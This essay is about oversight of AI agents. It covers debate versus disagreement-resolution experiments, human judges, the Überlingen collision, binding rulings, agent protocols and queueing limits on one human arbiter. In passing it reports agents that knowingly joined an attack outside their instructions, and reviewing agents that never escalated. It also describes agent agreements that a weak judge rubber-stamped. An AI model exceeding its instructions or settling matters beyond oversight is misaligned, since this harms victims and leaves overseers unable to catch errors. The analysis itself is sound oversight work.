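Here R is the share of cases in which the advisers end up agreeing on the right answer, and S is the share in which they end up disagreeing. The judge accepts an agreement with probability a. If the advisers still disagree, the judge picks one of their two answers with probability d, and that answer is right with probability q. Agreement on a wrong answer adds almost nothing, because the judge nearly always accepts it.

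In a debate, the advisers can't change their answers, so R is 0, S is 1, and accuracy depends almost entirely on the judge's ability to pick the right side. In disagreement resolution, S is small. Suppose the advisers agree on the right answer in 60% of cases, agree on the wrong one in 38%, and still disagree in 2%, and that a and d are both 1. A judge that guesses in the remaining disputes scores 61%, only one percentage point less than a judge that always picks the right side. The actual figures were close to these. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, only 12 of the 619 completed cases ended in disagreement.

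The paper also proves that disagreement resolution beats debate for sufficiently weak judges if the advisers' confidence is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often they are right. The proof measures miscalibration by β, the average squared gap between an adviser's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if it was right, 0 if it was wrong). The chance that both advisers finish on the right answer is then at least 1 − 8β, which is a useful guarantee only if β is below 0.125. If we average the paper's measurements over all the advisers' moves, β is between 0.24 and 0.27 for each of the four, roughly what an adviser would get by always claiming 50% confidence. The theorem therefore can't explain the procedure's success, and the case for the procedure rests on the experiment.

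The experiment supports a narrower claim than the average suggests. Always siding with the stronger adviser would have scored 64.6%, more than any of the procedures, and a company could often learn from past cases which adviser was stronger. But disagreement resolution did more than hand the decision to the stronger adviser. When Jiang and colleagues rebalanced the questions so that each adviser was right about half the time, disagreement resolution beat debate in 11 of 12 comparisons, averaging 59% against debate's 42%.

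The choice of advisers mattered a great deal. With GPT-4o and Claude, separate advice beat disagreement resolution, entirely because of the hardest benchmark, where it scored about 57% compared with about 38%. On that benchmark, letting the advisers influence each other evidently led them to agree on many wrong answers, while separate advice still gave the judge a right answer to choose.

The judge's strength also mattered. With the same pair, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points on average for the weakest judges but lost to it by about 3 points for stronger ones, presumably because a stronger judge can learn more from an argument between two sides. This calls for caution in applying the results to a competent stock manager, who may be more like the stronger judges.

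### Oversight, or agents settling matters alone

GPT-4o-mini accepted the advisers' agreement in 605 of 607 cases. Its accuracy figures imply that at least 215 of the agreements it accepted were wrong, so it hardly checked them. A program that copied the agreed answer would have scored about the same. In Jiang and colleagues' test of disagreement resolution, the agents effectively settled matters themselves, and the judge almost always approved the result.

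That could still be useful, because fewer disputes reach a person if the advisers are honest and usually right. But the paper assumes honest advisers and acknowledges that both debate and disagreement resolution are vulnerable without them. Even honest advisers can produce false consensus.

At the retailer, the two agents might list their conflicts and agree on 400 because the delivery note is newer than the warehouse count. The manager would probably approve this because the transcript would seem sensible, but nobody would have asked her whether uninspected goods count as available. Agents can reasonably settle a dispute when a current record answers it. When the dispute is about a definition or a choice between goals, the company should send it to someone with authority, even if the agents have since agreed.

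Searching for a crux is useful in those cases too, because the crux can go at the top of the case file. The manager should then see both agents' original answers, the crux, and independent evidence about it. Her review counts as oversight only if she has a way to find out that an agreement between the agents is wrong, and she can't find that out just by reading a polished explanation of it.

### When the judges are people

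Nobody yet knows whether people would approve agents' agreements as readily as GPT-4o-mini did. The main recent experiments with human judges compare debate with a single adviser and don't test ways of resolving disagreements. They do show why it matters whether a judge lacks documents or expertise. A judge may decide well once she has the missing documents, but if she lacks expertise, she may still not know what to make of them.

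In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judges who did not have the documents. The 68 judges, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, assessed claims about the disease. They could question the two advisers, which both ran on GPT-4o and had reference articles to cite.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of people who lacked expertise. Its 507 participants judged statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. About half started with a false belief about the topic. The advisers ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and had no special access to documents. In both studies, the single adviser argued for the right answer half the time.

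| Study | What the judges lacked | Accuracy with a single adviser | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | The source articles | 61.4% before, 60.0% after | 63.2% before, 70.1% after |
| Carro and colleagues | Expertise | 51.3% before, 48.8% after | 41.3% before, 57.6% after |

Debate helped in both cases, but a single adviser didn't help in either. In the COVID-19 study, judges who started with the right answer gave it up about half the time when the adviser argued for the wrong one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position, so the problem also applies to ordinary approval screens. It describes a 2023 experiment in which many of the human judges' errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) recounts earlier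 work in which judges agreed more often with more capable advisers and became less accurate as a result.

A judge who relies on debaters for the facts can also be swayed by how they present them. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story but did not see the story itself. Changing how one side presented its case moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right. The study used only changes that had swayed at least one model in a trial run, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates. People were also right more often when the side with the truth spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%).

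Among the participants who explained their verdicts, those who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The study doesn't establish that relying on evidence caused the difference, since better reasoners may mention it more often. But the result is another reason for a company to attach the documents. The manager can then read them herself instead of relying on the debaters' accounts, which makes much of what debate did for the COVID-19 judges unnecessary.

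This distinction also helps explain older results. According to Carro and colleagues, short debates failed to help people answer hard reading questions in 2022. Debates did help in studies from 2023 and 2024 in which the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. When a 2024 study removed that advantage, model judges no longer did consistently better with a debate than when they answered the question themselves. Much of debate's early promise thus came from settings where the judge lacked information that a good case file would include.

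The 2026 result for people without expertise is more relevant to the Christmas forecasts. It is encouraging but modest, because people who read a debate were right 57.6% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Their confidence was somewhat informative. Among all participants who had read a debate on the question they judged, including those who later discussed it in groups, 61% were right. Among the 28% of them who put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right. The gap in expertise may widen as agents improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four tests of oversight in which debate succeeded most often at a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

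Model judges are a poor guide to how people respond. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Gemma-3-4B's from 72% to 48%. Gemma-3-4B was also one of the two judges in the experiment with 620 questions, which may partly explain why debate scored badly there. The three procedures could rank differently with human judges.

Until someone runs that comparison, the retailer has to choose on partial evidence. For the Christmas order, the manager has both forecasts but lacks the statistics to judge between them, so a short debate may help her, provided she can check each factual claim against the file. She should read the two cases twice, switching the order the second time, and write down which piece of evidence decided her choice. If she can't name one, the company should ask someone who knows forecasting.

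## Making the decision bind the agents

After the stock manager decides, the agents still have to act on her decision. If she types "inspected goods only" into the purchasing agent's chat, the sales agent never receives it, and the purchasing agent may lose it when the session ends. She needs to issue a ruling, a short written order that the agents can follow and that software can use to check whether they did.

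### What a ruling has to contain

In the dispute over the 400 units on the dock, the ruling might look like this.

| Part | Ruling 17, stock manager, 10:06 |
|---|---|
| Definition | "Available" means that the goods have passed inspection |
| Finding | 400 boxes are on the dock and none has passed inspection, so 0 units are available |
| Who is bound | The purchasing, sales and web-shop agents, and any agent that later reports or reserves stock |
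| What stops | The purchasing agent's change of the stock page to 400. The sales agent's out-of-stock email |
| What proceeds | By 10:10, the sales agent tells the customer that a delivery has arrived and should be on sale from noon if it passes inspection |
| How long it holds | The finding: until someone records the inspection result. The definition: until the stock manager or the head of operations replaces it |
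| What outranks it | A product recall, or a written decision by the head of operations. An agent that receives a conflicting instruction from anyone else stops and escalates |
| Confirmation | By 10:08, each agent returns the ruling's number and answers a test question: if 600 units arrive and 250 have passed inspection, how many are available? |

The definition and the finding need separate expiry conditions. If the manager ruled only that "0 units are available", the sales agent might still turn customers away in the afternoon.

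The ruling also has to reach agents that took no part in the dispute. The web-shop agent never disagreed with anyone, but it could still start reserving uninspected goods. AWS's guidance on AI arbiters, *AGENTREL04-BP01 Implement the arbiter agent pattern for coordinated multi-agent systems*, which offers no test results, has the arbiter publish its decisions back to the agents that asked for them. A definition has to reach more agents than that, so the retailer should put the ruling in the shared record and load it into every new session of every agent it binds.

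The test question checks whether an agent can apply the definition, since a reply of "understood" proves little. Asking only for today's stock figure would not be enough, because the sales agent was already reporting zero for the wrong reason and would pass. An agent that answers 250 has at least applied the definition once.

Some confirmations will go missing, and sending more messages can't make everyone certain, as in the two generals problem. The company should therefore decide in advance what happens when one doesn't arrive. The retailer could block an agent's access to the stock page and customer email until the agent confirms.

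Software can enforce parts of the ruling directly, for example by rejecting any stock figure higher than the number of inspected units. This is safer than relying on the written ruling alone. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their instructions and joined it anyway. But software can't easily judge whether an email gives a customer the right impression, so someone should still read a few of the emails.

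### The collision at Überlingen

The line about what outranks the ruling matters because agents may otherwise answer that question differently, as two flight crews did in 2002, which contributed to a collision. On the night of 1 July, a Tupolev 154 with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots were flying at about 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen, in southern Germany. All 71 people died. This account follows *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

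Each aircraft carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby traffic and, if there is a risk of collision, advises the pilots to climb or descend. When both aircraft have it, the two systems coordinate to advise one crew to climb and the other to descend, and that night both systems gave the correct advice.

| Time (UTC) | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
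| 21:34:49 | | The controller in Zurich tells the crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS advises a descent, and the crew complies | The crew begins to descend as TCAS advises a climb |
| 21:35:03 | | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS advises a faster descent | |
| 21:35:19 | The crew reports its TCAS descent by radio | |
| 21:35:24 | | TCAS advises a faster climb |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

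The controller didn't know that TCAS had advised either crew. Controllers depended on pilots to report such advice by radio. The Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after receiving it, but the report overlapped with other transmissions, and the controller said afterwards that he hadn't noticed it. When the report came, he had already seen the Tupolev start down and had turned back to a third aircraft that was calling him.

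The Tupolev's crew noticed the conflict. "It says: climb," the copilot said, and the pilot in command replied, "He is guiding us down." The copilot questioned the descent twice, but he had no official function on that flight. The documents also disagreed about who was in command. The airline's named the pilot in the left seat, while the aviation ministry's named the instructor in the right. The BFU concluded that the instructor was in command.

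The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Either source of advice alone could have kept them apart. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. If both crews had followed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended.

The Tupolev's operations manual gave the controller the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The BFU lists incomplete and partly contradictory international rules among the causes. But giving the controller priority everywhere would not have prevented this collision. TCAS had instructed both crews, while the controller had spoken only to the Tupolev. The Boeing's crew therefore had no instruction from him to put ahead of TCAS and would still have descended. An order of authority works only if whoever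 ranks first has instructed everyone involved.

In October 2002, the investigators recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets the international rules, require pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would be too dangerous. In their final report, quoted by FlightGlobal, they explained that the system is designed so that the only procedure after TCAS gives advice is to follow it. They also asked ICAO to develop a way to send the advice to controllers automatically. ICAO now agrees that TCAS comes first, according to *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* on the aviation website Code7700.

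A clear rule doesn't guarantee that people follow it. In June 2011, two aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other near Bern. One crew had followed TCAS at first and then gone back to the controller's instructions. This account comes from a news summary of the Swiss investigation posted by a forum user, Squawk7777 (2013).

The retailer could make the same mistake with stock. Suppose the wholesale order for 300 units and the web shop's reservation of 250 compete for the 400 units, and the two agents agree to cut the reservation to 100. The manager, unaware of this, tells the sales agent to cut the wholesale order to 150. If the sales agent obeys her while the web-shop agent keeps to the agreement, 150 units stay on the shelf and the wholesale customer gets half an order. To prevent this, the company can suspend agreements between agents as soon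 as a case goes to the manager, show her any they have already made, and send her ruling to both agents.

The retailer can rank the stock manager's ruling above the agents' decisions because she usually has minutes or hours to decide, with an automatic stop above her ruling for emergencies such as a recall. Aviation ranks the machine above the person because TCAS is a last line of defence for the final seconds, when a controller may not have the latest information.

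### How much one agent may overrule another

Companies also have to decide which disputes an agent may settle with binding effect before any person sees them. Ali's tests of reviewing agents measured the effects of two rules for this. Broad override made every recommendation by the reviewer binding. The evidence gate made a recommendation binding only if the reviewer showed that the original proposal broke the limit and that its replacement respected it, and a program checked both claims against the task data.

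The gate's effect depends on whether the original proposal is correct (the best option that respects the limit), suboptimal (respects the limit but isn't the best) or violating (breaks the limit). The gate blocks any change to a correct or suboptimal proposal, so it can't spoil the first or improve the second. The experiment was needed to measure these gains and losses.

In the spatial task, the reviewer had to choose a policy close to the preferences of seven parties and within a set distance of one protected party's position. In the portfolio task, it had to choose the set of public projects with the greatest benefit while staying within a budget and giving a protected group minimum coverage. The table shows how often the gate ended with the best option, minus how often broad override did, in percentage points. Each figure comes from 96 tasks.

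| Task and model | Correct | Violating | Suboptimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, Qwen | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Spatial, Mistral | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Portfolio, Qwen | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Portfolio, Mistral | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

Under broad override, each model made 85 correct spatial proposals out of 96 wrong, while the gate left them unchanged, which accounts for the 88.5 points. In the portfolio task, however, broad override let Qwen turn 51.0% of suboptimal proposals into the best option and Mistral 87.5%, and the gate prevented all of those improvements.

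To find out which rule is better overall, a company has to weight each effect by how often that state occurs:

Δ = π(C)·δ(C) + π(V)·δ(V) + π(U)·δ(U)

C, V and U stand for correct, violating and suboptimal proposals. π is the share of proposals in each state, and δ is the figure from the table. If Δ is positive, the gate is the better option.

For Mistral's portfolios, violating proposals contribute nothing, so only the mix of correct and suboptimal ones matters. Let c be the share of correct proposals among those that respect the limits. The two rules do equally well when 40.6c = 87.5(1 − c), which gives c = 87.5/128.1, or 68.3%. Per 100 such proposals, the gate produces about 15 more best choices than the other rule if 80% are correct, but about 23 fewer if half are. The break-even share is 46.2% for Qwen's portfolios but only 6.6% for Mistral's spatial proposals, so a company can't apply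 the figure from one task to another.

It also can't assume that most proposals are correct. When the models wrote their own proposals for the 96 spatial tasks, Mistral produced 4 correct, 3 violating and 89 suboptimal ones. Broad review then fixed six of Mistral's errors but spoiled all four correct proposals. Qwen started with eight correct proposals, and broad review fixed two of its errors but spoiled seven of the correct ones.

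The formula counts only best choices, but breaking a limit may be much worse than missing the best option. With equal numbers of portfolio proposals in each state, the gate raised the share of decisions that respected the limits by 28.5 percentage points for Qwen and 4.2 for Mistral. A company that cares mainly about the limits might therefore choose the gate even when Δ is negative.

Ali suggests, without testing it, that reviewers could correct provable violations themselves and pass other improvements to a vote or a person. At the retailer, a budget agent could block an order that exceeds the spending limit, but it would have to send any idea for a better order to the manager. The company would need software to send these ideas automatically, because neither model escalated anything in 288 reviews when escalation was optional.

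The study is a single-author preprint that tested two small models in compressed form. Each model reviewed proposals for tasks with seven listed options and a computable answer. None of the reviewers were people, so the spoilage figures aren't an estimate of how often a stock manager would overrule a good decision. The gate also couldn't check her ruling on "available", because no program can check whether a definition is right. The gate is better suited to limiting what agents may do to each other's decisions.

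### How agent protocols wait for a person

While the manager decides, something has to hold the agents' actions. Two open standards include a way to pause: the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent give tasks to another.

In MCP's July 2026 version, a tool that needs an answer ends the call with a result marked "input required". *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) specifies that this result can contain questions and a string that records where the tool stopped. The application asks the person the questions, then repeats the original call with the answers and the string. Previously, the connection had to stay open while the tool waited, according to Model Context Protocol's announcement (2026).

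The person answers in a short form with simple fields, such as a number or a choice from a list. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) distinguishes between accepting, declining and cancelling. A closed window or a page that fails to load counts as cancelling, so a tool shouldn't treat cancelling as a refusal. A form can also have default values. If one agent's figure is the default, a busy manager can rule for that agent just by pressing "Submit".

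The manager's answer applies only to the repeated call. The specification recommends tying the string to one user and one request and giving it a short expiry, but this doesn't stop someone from using the same answer twice before the string expires. If the string expires after an hour and the manager takes three hours to answer, the tool should reject the repeated call and may have to ask again. For long jobs, Model Context Protocol (2026) lists a separate extension that lets an application send input to a task already under way.

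In A2A, an agent works on a task until the task finishes or pauses in an interrupted state, which A2A's *Life of a Task* names as "input-required" or "auth-required". The agent uses "input-required" when it needs more input from the user, as Google Cloud's *REST Resource* explains, and "auth-required" when it lacks permission for a step. If the agent was working for another agent, that agent can pause its own task too, and so on up the chain until the request reaches a person.

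AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that develops identity software for agents, examines what happens when the human's answer reaches the agents. The working draft of A2A leaves others to define what a permission covers, how long it lasts and how someone can revoke it. Agents must not treat the pause as permission, or assume that one permission covers later messages in the same task. The company therefore has to supply most of what the retailer's ruling contains.

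AGNTCY's example of a fuller permission names the approver, the agents, the task, the allowed action, the system it affects and an expiry time. AGNTCY says its own software doesn't issue such permissions yet. It also points out that software can check a named action but not a goal written in ordinary prose. For example, the retailer's system can enforce "do not change the stock page to 400" but can't reliably enforce "be fair to wholesale customers".

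Both protocols pause only the agent or tool that asks. If the sales agent stops to ask about "available", the purchasing agent can still publish 400. The company's own software has to detect that the two tasks conflict and pause both.

### When the agents belong to different companies

The stock manager can bind the retailer's agents because the retailer runs all of them. She has no such authority over a supplier's agent. If that agent bills for 400 units and a count at the dock finds 380, she can tell her own agents to record 380 and withhold payment for the other 20, but she can't make the supplier's agent issue a credit note. Nor can the supplier's manager make the retailer's agents pay. Unless a contract names someone whose decision binds both companies, they have to negotiate or go to court.

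Aviation authorities had settled that question before the Überlingen collision. The planes collided over Germany, but a letter of agreement made the control centre in Zurich responsible for that airspace. Having one named authority also created a single point of failure. More than two minutes before the collision, an alarm alerted a controller in Karlsruhe, Germany, to the conflict, but he couldn't reach Zurich by phone. A contract between companies should therefore also name a deputy arbiter and specify what the agents do if neither arbiter responds.

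It should also specify which disputes the arbiter decides, which records each company must hand over, and which figure applies until the arbiter rules. For the missing 20 units, the supplier might have to produce its packing log and the retailer its dock footage. The retailer might pay for 380 units until the ruling.

Each company then has to issue the arbiter's decision to its own agents. According to AGNTCY, A2A's guidance is that developers should treat extension data from outside parties as untrusted. That is sensible here, because otherwise the supplier's agent could falsely claim that an arbiter had ruled in its favour, and the retailer's agent would pay. The retailer's agents should act on a ruling only once it appears in the retailer's shared record.

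Digital credentials can help with part of this. AGNTCY's software issues signed badges that let one company check who published another company's agent, though each company still has to decide whether to trust the issuer. A valid badge would show the retailer that it is dealing with the supplier's agent, but the contract has to specify whether that agent may concede 20 units on the supplier's behalf.

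## Calculating how many agents one person can arbitrate for

The stock manager can settle disputes between two agents while doing her other work, but with 30 agents, disputes may arrive faster than she can decide them, and even good rulings will come too late to help. Methods for predicting how many agents it takes to reach that point come mostly from research on people who supervise robots.

### Twenty agents on paper

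In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich measured a robot's independence by its neglect time, which is how long it keeps working acceptably after a person stops attending to it. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it working acceptably again.

Suppose an agent works acceptably for 57 minutes and then needs three minutes of the manager's attention. While it works, she has time for 57 / 3 = 19 other interactions of the same length. Including the first agent, that makes 20:

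fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Each agent takes up three minutes of the arbitrator's time in every 60, or 5%, so 20 agents take up all of it. Even then, she can handle all 20 without delay only if their requests arrive at even intervals. If two arrive in the same minute, one has to wait.

The formula looks more exact than its inputs are. Olsen and Goodrich note that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to run into trouble, so fan-out rises even though the robots get no more work done. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004) divides interaction time into choosing which robot to attend to, recalling its situation, solving its problem and giving it a command. The first two parts take longer as the number of robots grows, so an interaction time measured with two agents will be too short for 20.

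Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without a user. They put simulated robots in random places with random goals and timed how long the robots made progress. The measured times were consistently too high. Videotapes of users showed that they often saw a robot heading for a dead end and redirected it early. They also gave robots shorter tasks than necessary because they didn't trust the robots to get around small obstacles.

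*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) splits neglect time into how long the robot can manage by itself and how long the person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper bound on fan-out, and the number a person actually achieves falls further below that bound as the gap between the two times grows. In the paper's validation study, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out, as the researchers had predicted. As a rough illustration, suppose each agent can work alone for 57 minutes but the manager trusts it for only 27. The original formula then gives 27 / 3 + 1 = 10 agents instead of 20.

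### The cost of waiting

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a machine spends waiting for a person:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each of the agents above also waits six minutes before the manager starts on its problem, the result is 57 / (3 + 6) + 1, or about 7.3. An agent may wait because she is busy with another one or hasn't noticed the problem. It also waits while she thinks, but the formula already counts that as interaction time.

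To measure the waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a bombing mission. The drones followed their routes by themselves, and the person changed the plan when something unexpected happened. The people were split into four groups of three, each with a more automated display than the last. With the most automated display, the software armed and fired the weapons unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds. This human-on-the-loop arrangement is called management by exception.

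People took 82 seconds on average to deal with a drone's problem once they turned to it. Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds, while waits caused by people not noticing the problem averaged 264 seconds. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the busier sessions into the formula, its predictions fell by up to 67%. The predictions fell by 36% even under management by exception, because people didn't always notice when a drone needed attention.

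One display highlighted future bottlenecks and recommended ways to avoid them. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones' current problems, and they couldn't effectively control even their four drones. This is a reason for the retailer to let software detect disputes and open cases, so that the manager doesn't have to watch for them. But only three people used each display, so the exact percentages could easily change in a larger study. The percentages are also changes in a formula's output, since nobody in the experiment supervised more than four drones.

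The manager can work on one agent's problem while another waits, but adding waiting time to the denominator treats it as if it used up her attention. If we count only her own time, each agent needs three minutes in every 66, and she could serve 22 agents. Each of them would be stopped or working badly for nine of those 66 minutes. Whether the right answer is nearer 7 or 22 depends on how much harm an agent does in those nine minutes. The wait depends on the number of agents, so a company that measures a six-minute wait with 20 agents can't assume that seven agents would wait as long.

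Even if waiting did no harm, the manager shouldn't be busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell report that people perform significantly worse when their utilisation, the share of working time that cases take up, exceeds 70%. They cite a 2007 study by Cummings and Guerlain on supervising autonomous vehicles, Rouse's 1983 book on human-machine interaction and Schmidt's 1978 analysis of air traffic controllers' workload. At 70%, the original 20 agents become 14. None of these works is about a person reading disputes between software agents, so the figure is only a starting point for the retailer. (The errors that people make under such pressure are a subject of their own.)

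### Three ways that effort grows

Fan-out assumes that every agent adds the same amount of work. In *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, Sycara and Lewis distinguish three ways a person's effort can grow with the number of robots.

The operator's effort is constant when one command serves any number of robots, as when the operator draws a search area on a map and the robots divide it among themselves. Effort is proportional to the number of robots when each needs separate attention, such as having its route set, and a second person can then take half the robots. Effort grows faster than the number of robots when their tasks depend on each other. If two robots are pushing a box and one moves its corner, the operator has to make the other push its corner to straighten the path, and then the first needs attention again. Sycara and Lewis expect such control to be extremely difficult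 even with a few robots.

How much an arbiter's work grows as agents are added depends on the task. Ruling that "available" means "passed inspection" takes the same effort whether the ruling binds three agents or 300. The effort of approving each agent's largest order of the day grows in proportion to the number of agents. But disputes arise between agents, and the number of pairs that could disagree grows much faster than the number of agents. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n agents, so two agents form 1 pair, 10 form 45 and 20 form 190.

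This makes a small pilot misleading. Suppose the retailer pilots two agents that disagree once every 40 hours, and each ruling takes six minutes. With 2,400 minutes of neglect time and six minutes of interaction time, the fan-out formula gives 401 agents. But if every pair of agents disagrees that often, each agent will be in a dispute about every two hours once there are 20 of them. Neglect time is then not a fixed property of the agent but shrinks with every agent the company adds, so one person can arbitrate for at most 28 agents.

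### The retailer's queue

To find that limit, the retailer can treat the manager as a counter with a single clerk. Assume that disputes arise at random times and that she takes them in order of arrival. Her rulings average six minutes but also vary at random, with many short ones and a few long ones. If she did nothing else, she could make ten an hour. With λ cases arriving per hour, standard queueing theory gives the mean time from the start of a dispute to the ruling:

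mean time = 1 / (10 − λ) hours

Twenty agents form 190 pairs. If each pair has one dispute every 40 hours, the agents produce 190 / 40 = 4.75 cases an hour. The mean time is then 1 / 5.25 hours, or about 11 minutes.

| Agents | Pairs | Cases per hour | Utilisation | Mean time to a ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 4.75 | 47.5% | 11 minutes |
| 24 | 276 | 6.9 | 69% | 19 minutes |
| 28 | 378 | 9.45 | 94.5% | 109 minutes |
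| 29 | 406 | 10.15 | 101.5% | The backlog keeps growing |

Increasing the number of agents from 20 to 28, a 40% rise, doubles the number of cases and lengthens the time to a ruling almost tenfold. Waits rise so steeply because a busy manager has little spare time to catch up after several cases arrive together. At 29 agents, the manager receives 61 minutes of work every hour.

If each agent deals with only four others, 140 agents form 280 pairs and produce seven cases an hour, which gives 70% utilisation and a mean time of 20 minutes. That is almost six times as many agents as the manager could serve at about the same utilisation when they all dealt with each other. The retailer might limit contact in this way by putting the agents for toys, garden furniture and lamps in separate groups. But it would have to look for hidden links, since two agents that never exchange a message can still compete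 for the same budget or delivery van.

*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, uses the same kind of queue for cases that agents escalate to people. It notes that the escalation rule determines how many cases arrive, so a company must set the rule and its staffing together. If the retailer lowers the threshold for escalation and each pair produces a case every 20 hours instead of every 40, 24 agents will produce 13.8 cases an hour, and the manager will immediately fall behind.

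The table assumes that the manager works whenever the agents do. If 20 agents run day and night, they produce 114 cases a day, but she can decide only 80 in an eight-hour shift. To keep her at or below 70%, the retailer could run no more than 14 agents, and disputes that began in the evening would still wait until morning.

Some rulings also fail, and their cases come back. *Queue & AI* (2026), a model of teams that hand some of their tasks to AI, counts a workflow as stable only if the average human attention per task, including rework, stays below capacity. If one ruling in five doesn't hold, perhaps because an agent never received it, the 24 agents produce 8.6 cases an hour instead of 6.9, and the mean time to each ruling rises from 19 minutes to 44. The paper adds that AI looks cheaper than it is when its errors become someone else's work. If customer service repairs the manager's bad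 rulings without telling her, her queue won't include that work and will understate the load.

The queue doesn't have to grow without limit if the company pauses the agents involved in a dispute. With 28 agents, the formula implies that about 17 cases are open at once, so the average agent is a party to more than one. Paused agents couldn't start so many new disputes. Sycara and Lewis think it is more realistic to use a model of this kind, in which the robots' requests depend on how quickly the person serves them. The drawback of pausing is that agents sit idle for longer when the manager is slow.

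The number of cases is also an imperfect measure of the manager's burden. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person's attention and can withdraw a question if they find the answer themselves. Such agents may do best by asking more often, and the total cost still falls. The retailer should therefore base its estimate on the minutes she spends on cases, including those that agents withdraw after she has started them.

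### Faster agents and earlier harm

Suppose a new model lets the retailer's agents do the same work twice as fast, and they disagree just as often per task. Each pair now has a dispute every 20 hours, but the manager still takes six minutes to make a ruling. Twenty agents produce 9.5 cases an hour instead of 4.75, and the mean time to a ruling rises from 11 minutes to two hours. With 21 agents, she can't keep up. The team that runs the agents may see only the faster work, while the upgrade overloads the person who settles their disputes.

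A ruling may also come too late to prevent harm. According to *SARC*, escalation is structurally too slow when the expected wait is longer than the time before the cost of undoing the action starts to rise. This test is lenient because many waits are longer than the average. If harm occurs after 20 minutes, 24 agents seem to pass because the mean time to a ruling is 19 minutes, but about 36% of the rulings would come too late.

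A stricter approach is to decide what share of rulings must arrive in time. In the retailer's queue, the share that take longer than t hours is e^(−(10 − λ)t), where e is about 2.718. If the company wants at least 95% of rulings to arrive before any harm, the manager can serve this many agents when all of them deal with each other:

| Time until harm | Agents at normal speed | Agents at double speed |
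|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 24 | 17 |
| 30 minutes | 18 | 13 |
| 20 minutes | 9 | 6 |
| 10 minutes | None | None |

If faster agents also do harm in half the time, the retailer has to move down the table as well as across it. It might go from 24 agents with an hour before harm occurs to 13 agents with 30 minutes.

The last row includes cases such as a customer who wants an answer within ten minutes. The manager would miss the target even with only two agents and no queue, because about 19% of her rulings take longer than ten minutes. Since having fewer agents doesn't help, the company has to hold the actions until she rules, let the agents proceed on a provisional rule, or keep her out of those disputes.

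These figures are probably optimistic, because real disputes don't arise independently. One wrong delivery note can cause five agents to disagree with the warehouse system in the same minute, and the fifth case will wait behind the other four unless someone sees that a single ruling covers them all.

### Which case to take first

The calculation so far assumes a first-come, first-served queue. Robotics researchers have tested whether a better order would let one person serve more machines. Suppose two robots need help at the same time, one for ten minutes and the other for five. If the person takes the longer problem first, the robots are out of action for a total of 10 + 15 = 25 minutes. Taking the shorter one first reduces the total to 5 + 15 = 20 minutes.

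In *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control* (2006), Mau and Dolan developed a rule that favours short tasks but also accounts for when each arrived. They tested it in computer simulations, without human subjects. When tasks were of similar length, the rule cut downtime in large groups of robots by 30% to 36% compared with first come, first served. With a mixture of short, medium and long tasks, it cut downtime by up to 54%. The table shows how many of 25 robots the simulated person could serve within 180 units of time.

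| Average length of short, medium and long tasks | First come, first served | Mau and Dolan's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 25 and 45 | 6.6 | 11.1 |
| 5, 45 and 85 | 3.7 | 8.4 |
| 5, 85 and 165 | 1.8 | 6.5 |

The rule serves more robots partly because it puts off robots with long tasks. Mau and Dolan acknowledge that those robots may wait a very long time. They treat all tasks as equally important and leave weighting tasks by importance to future work.

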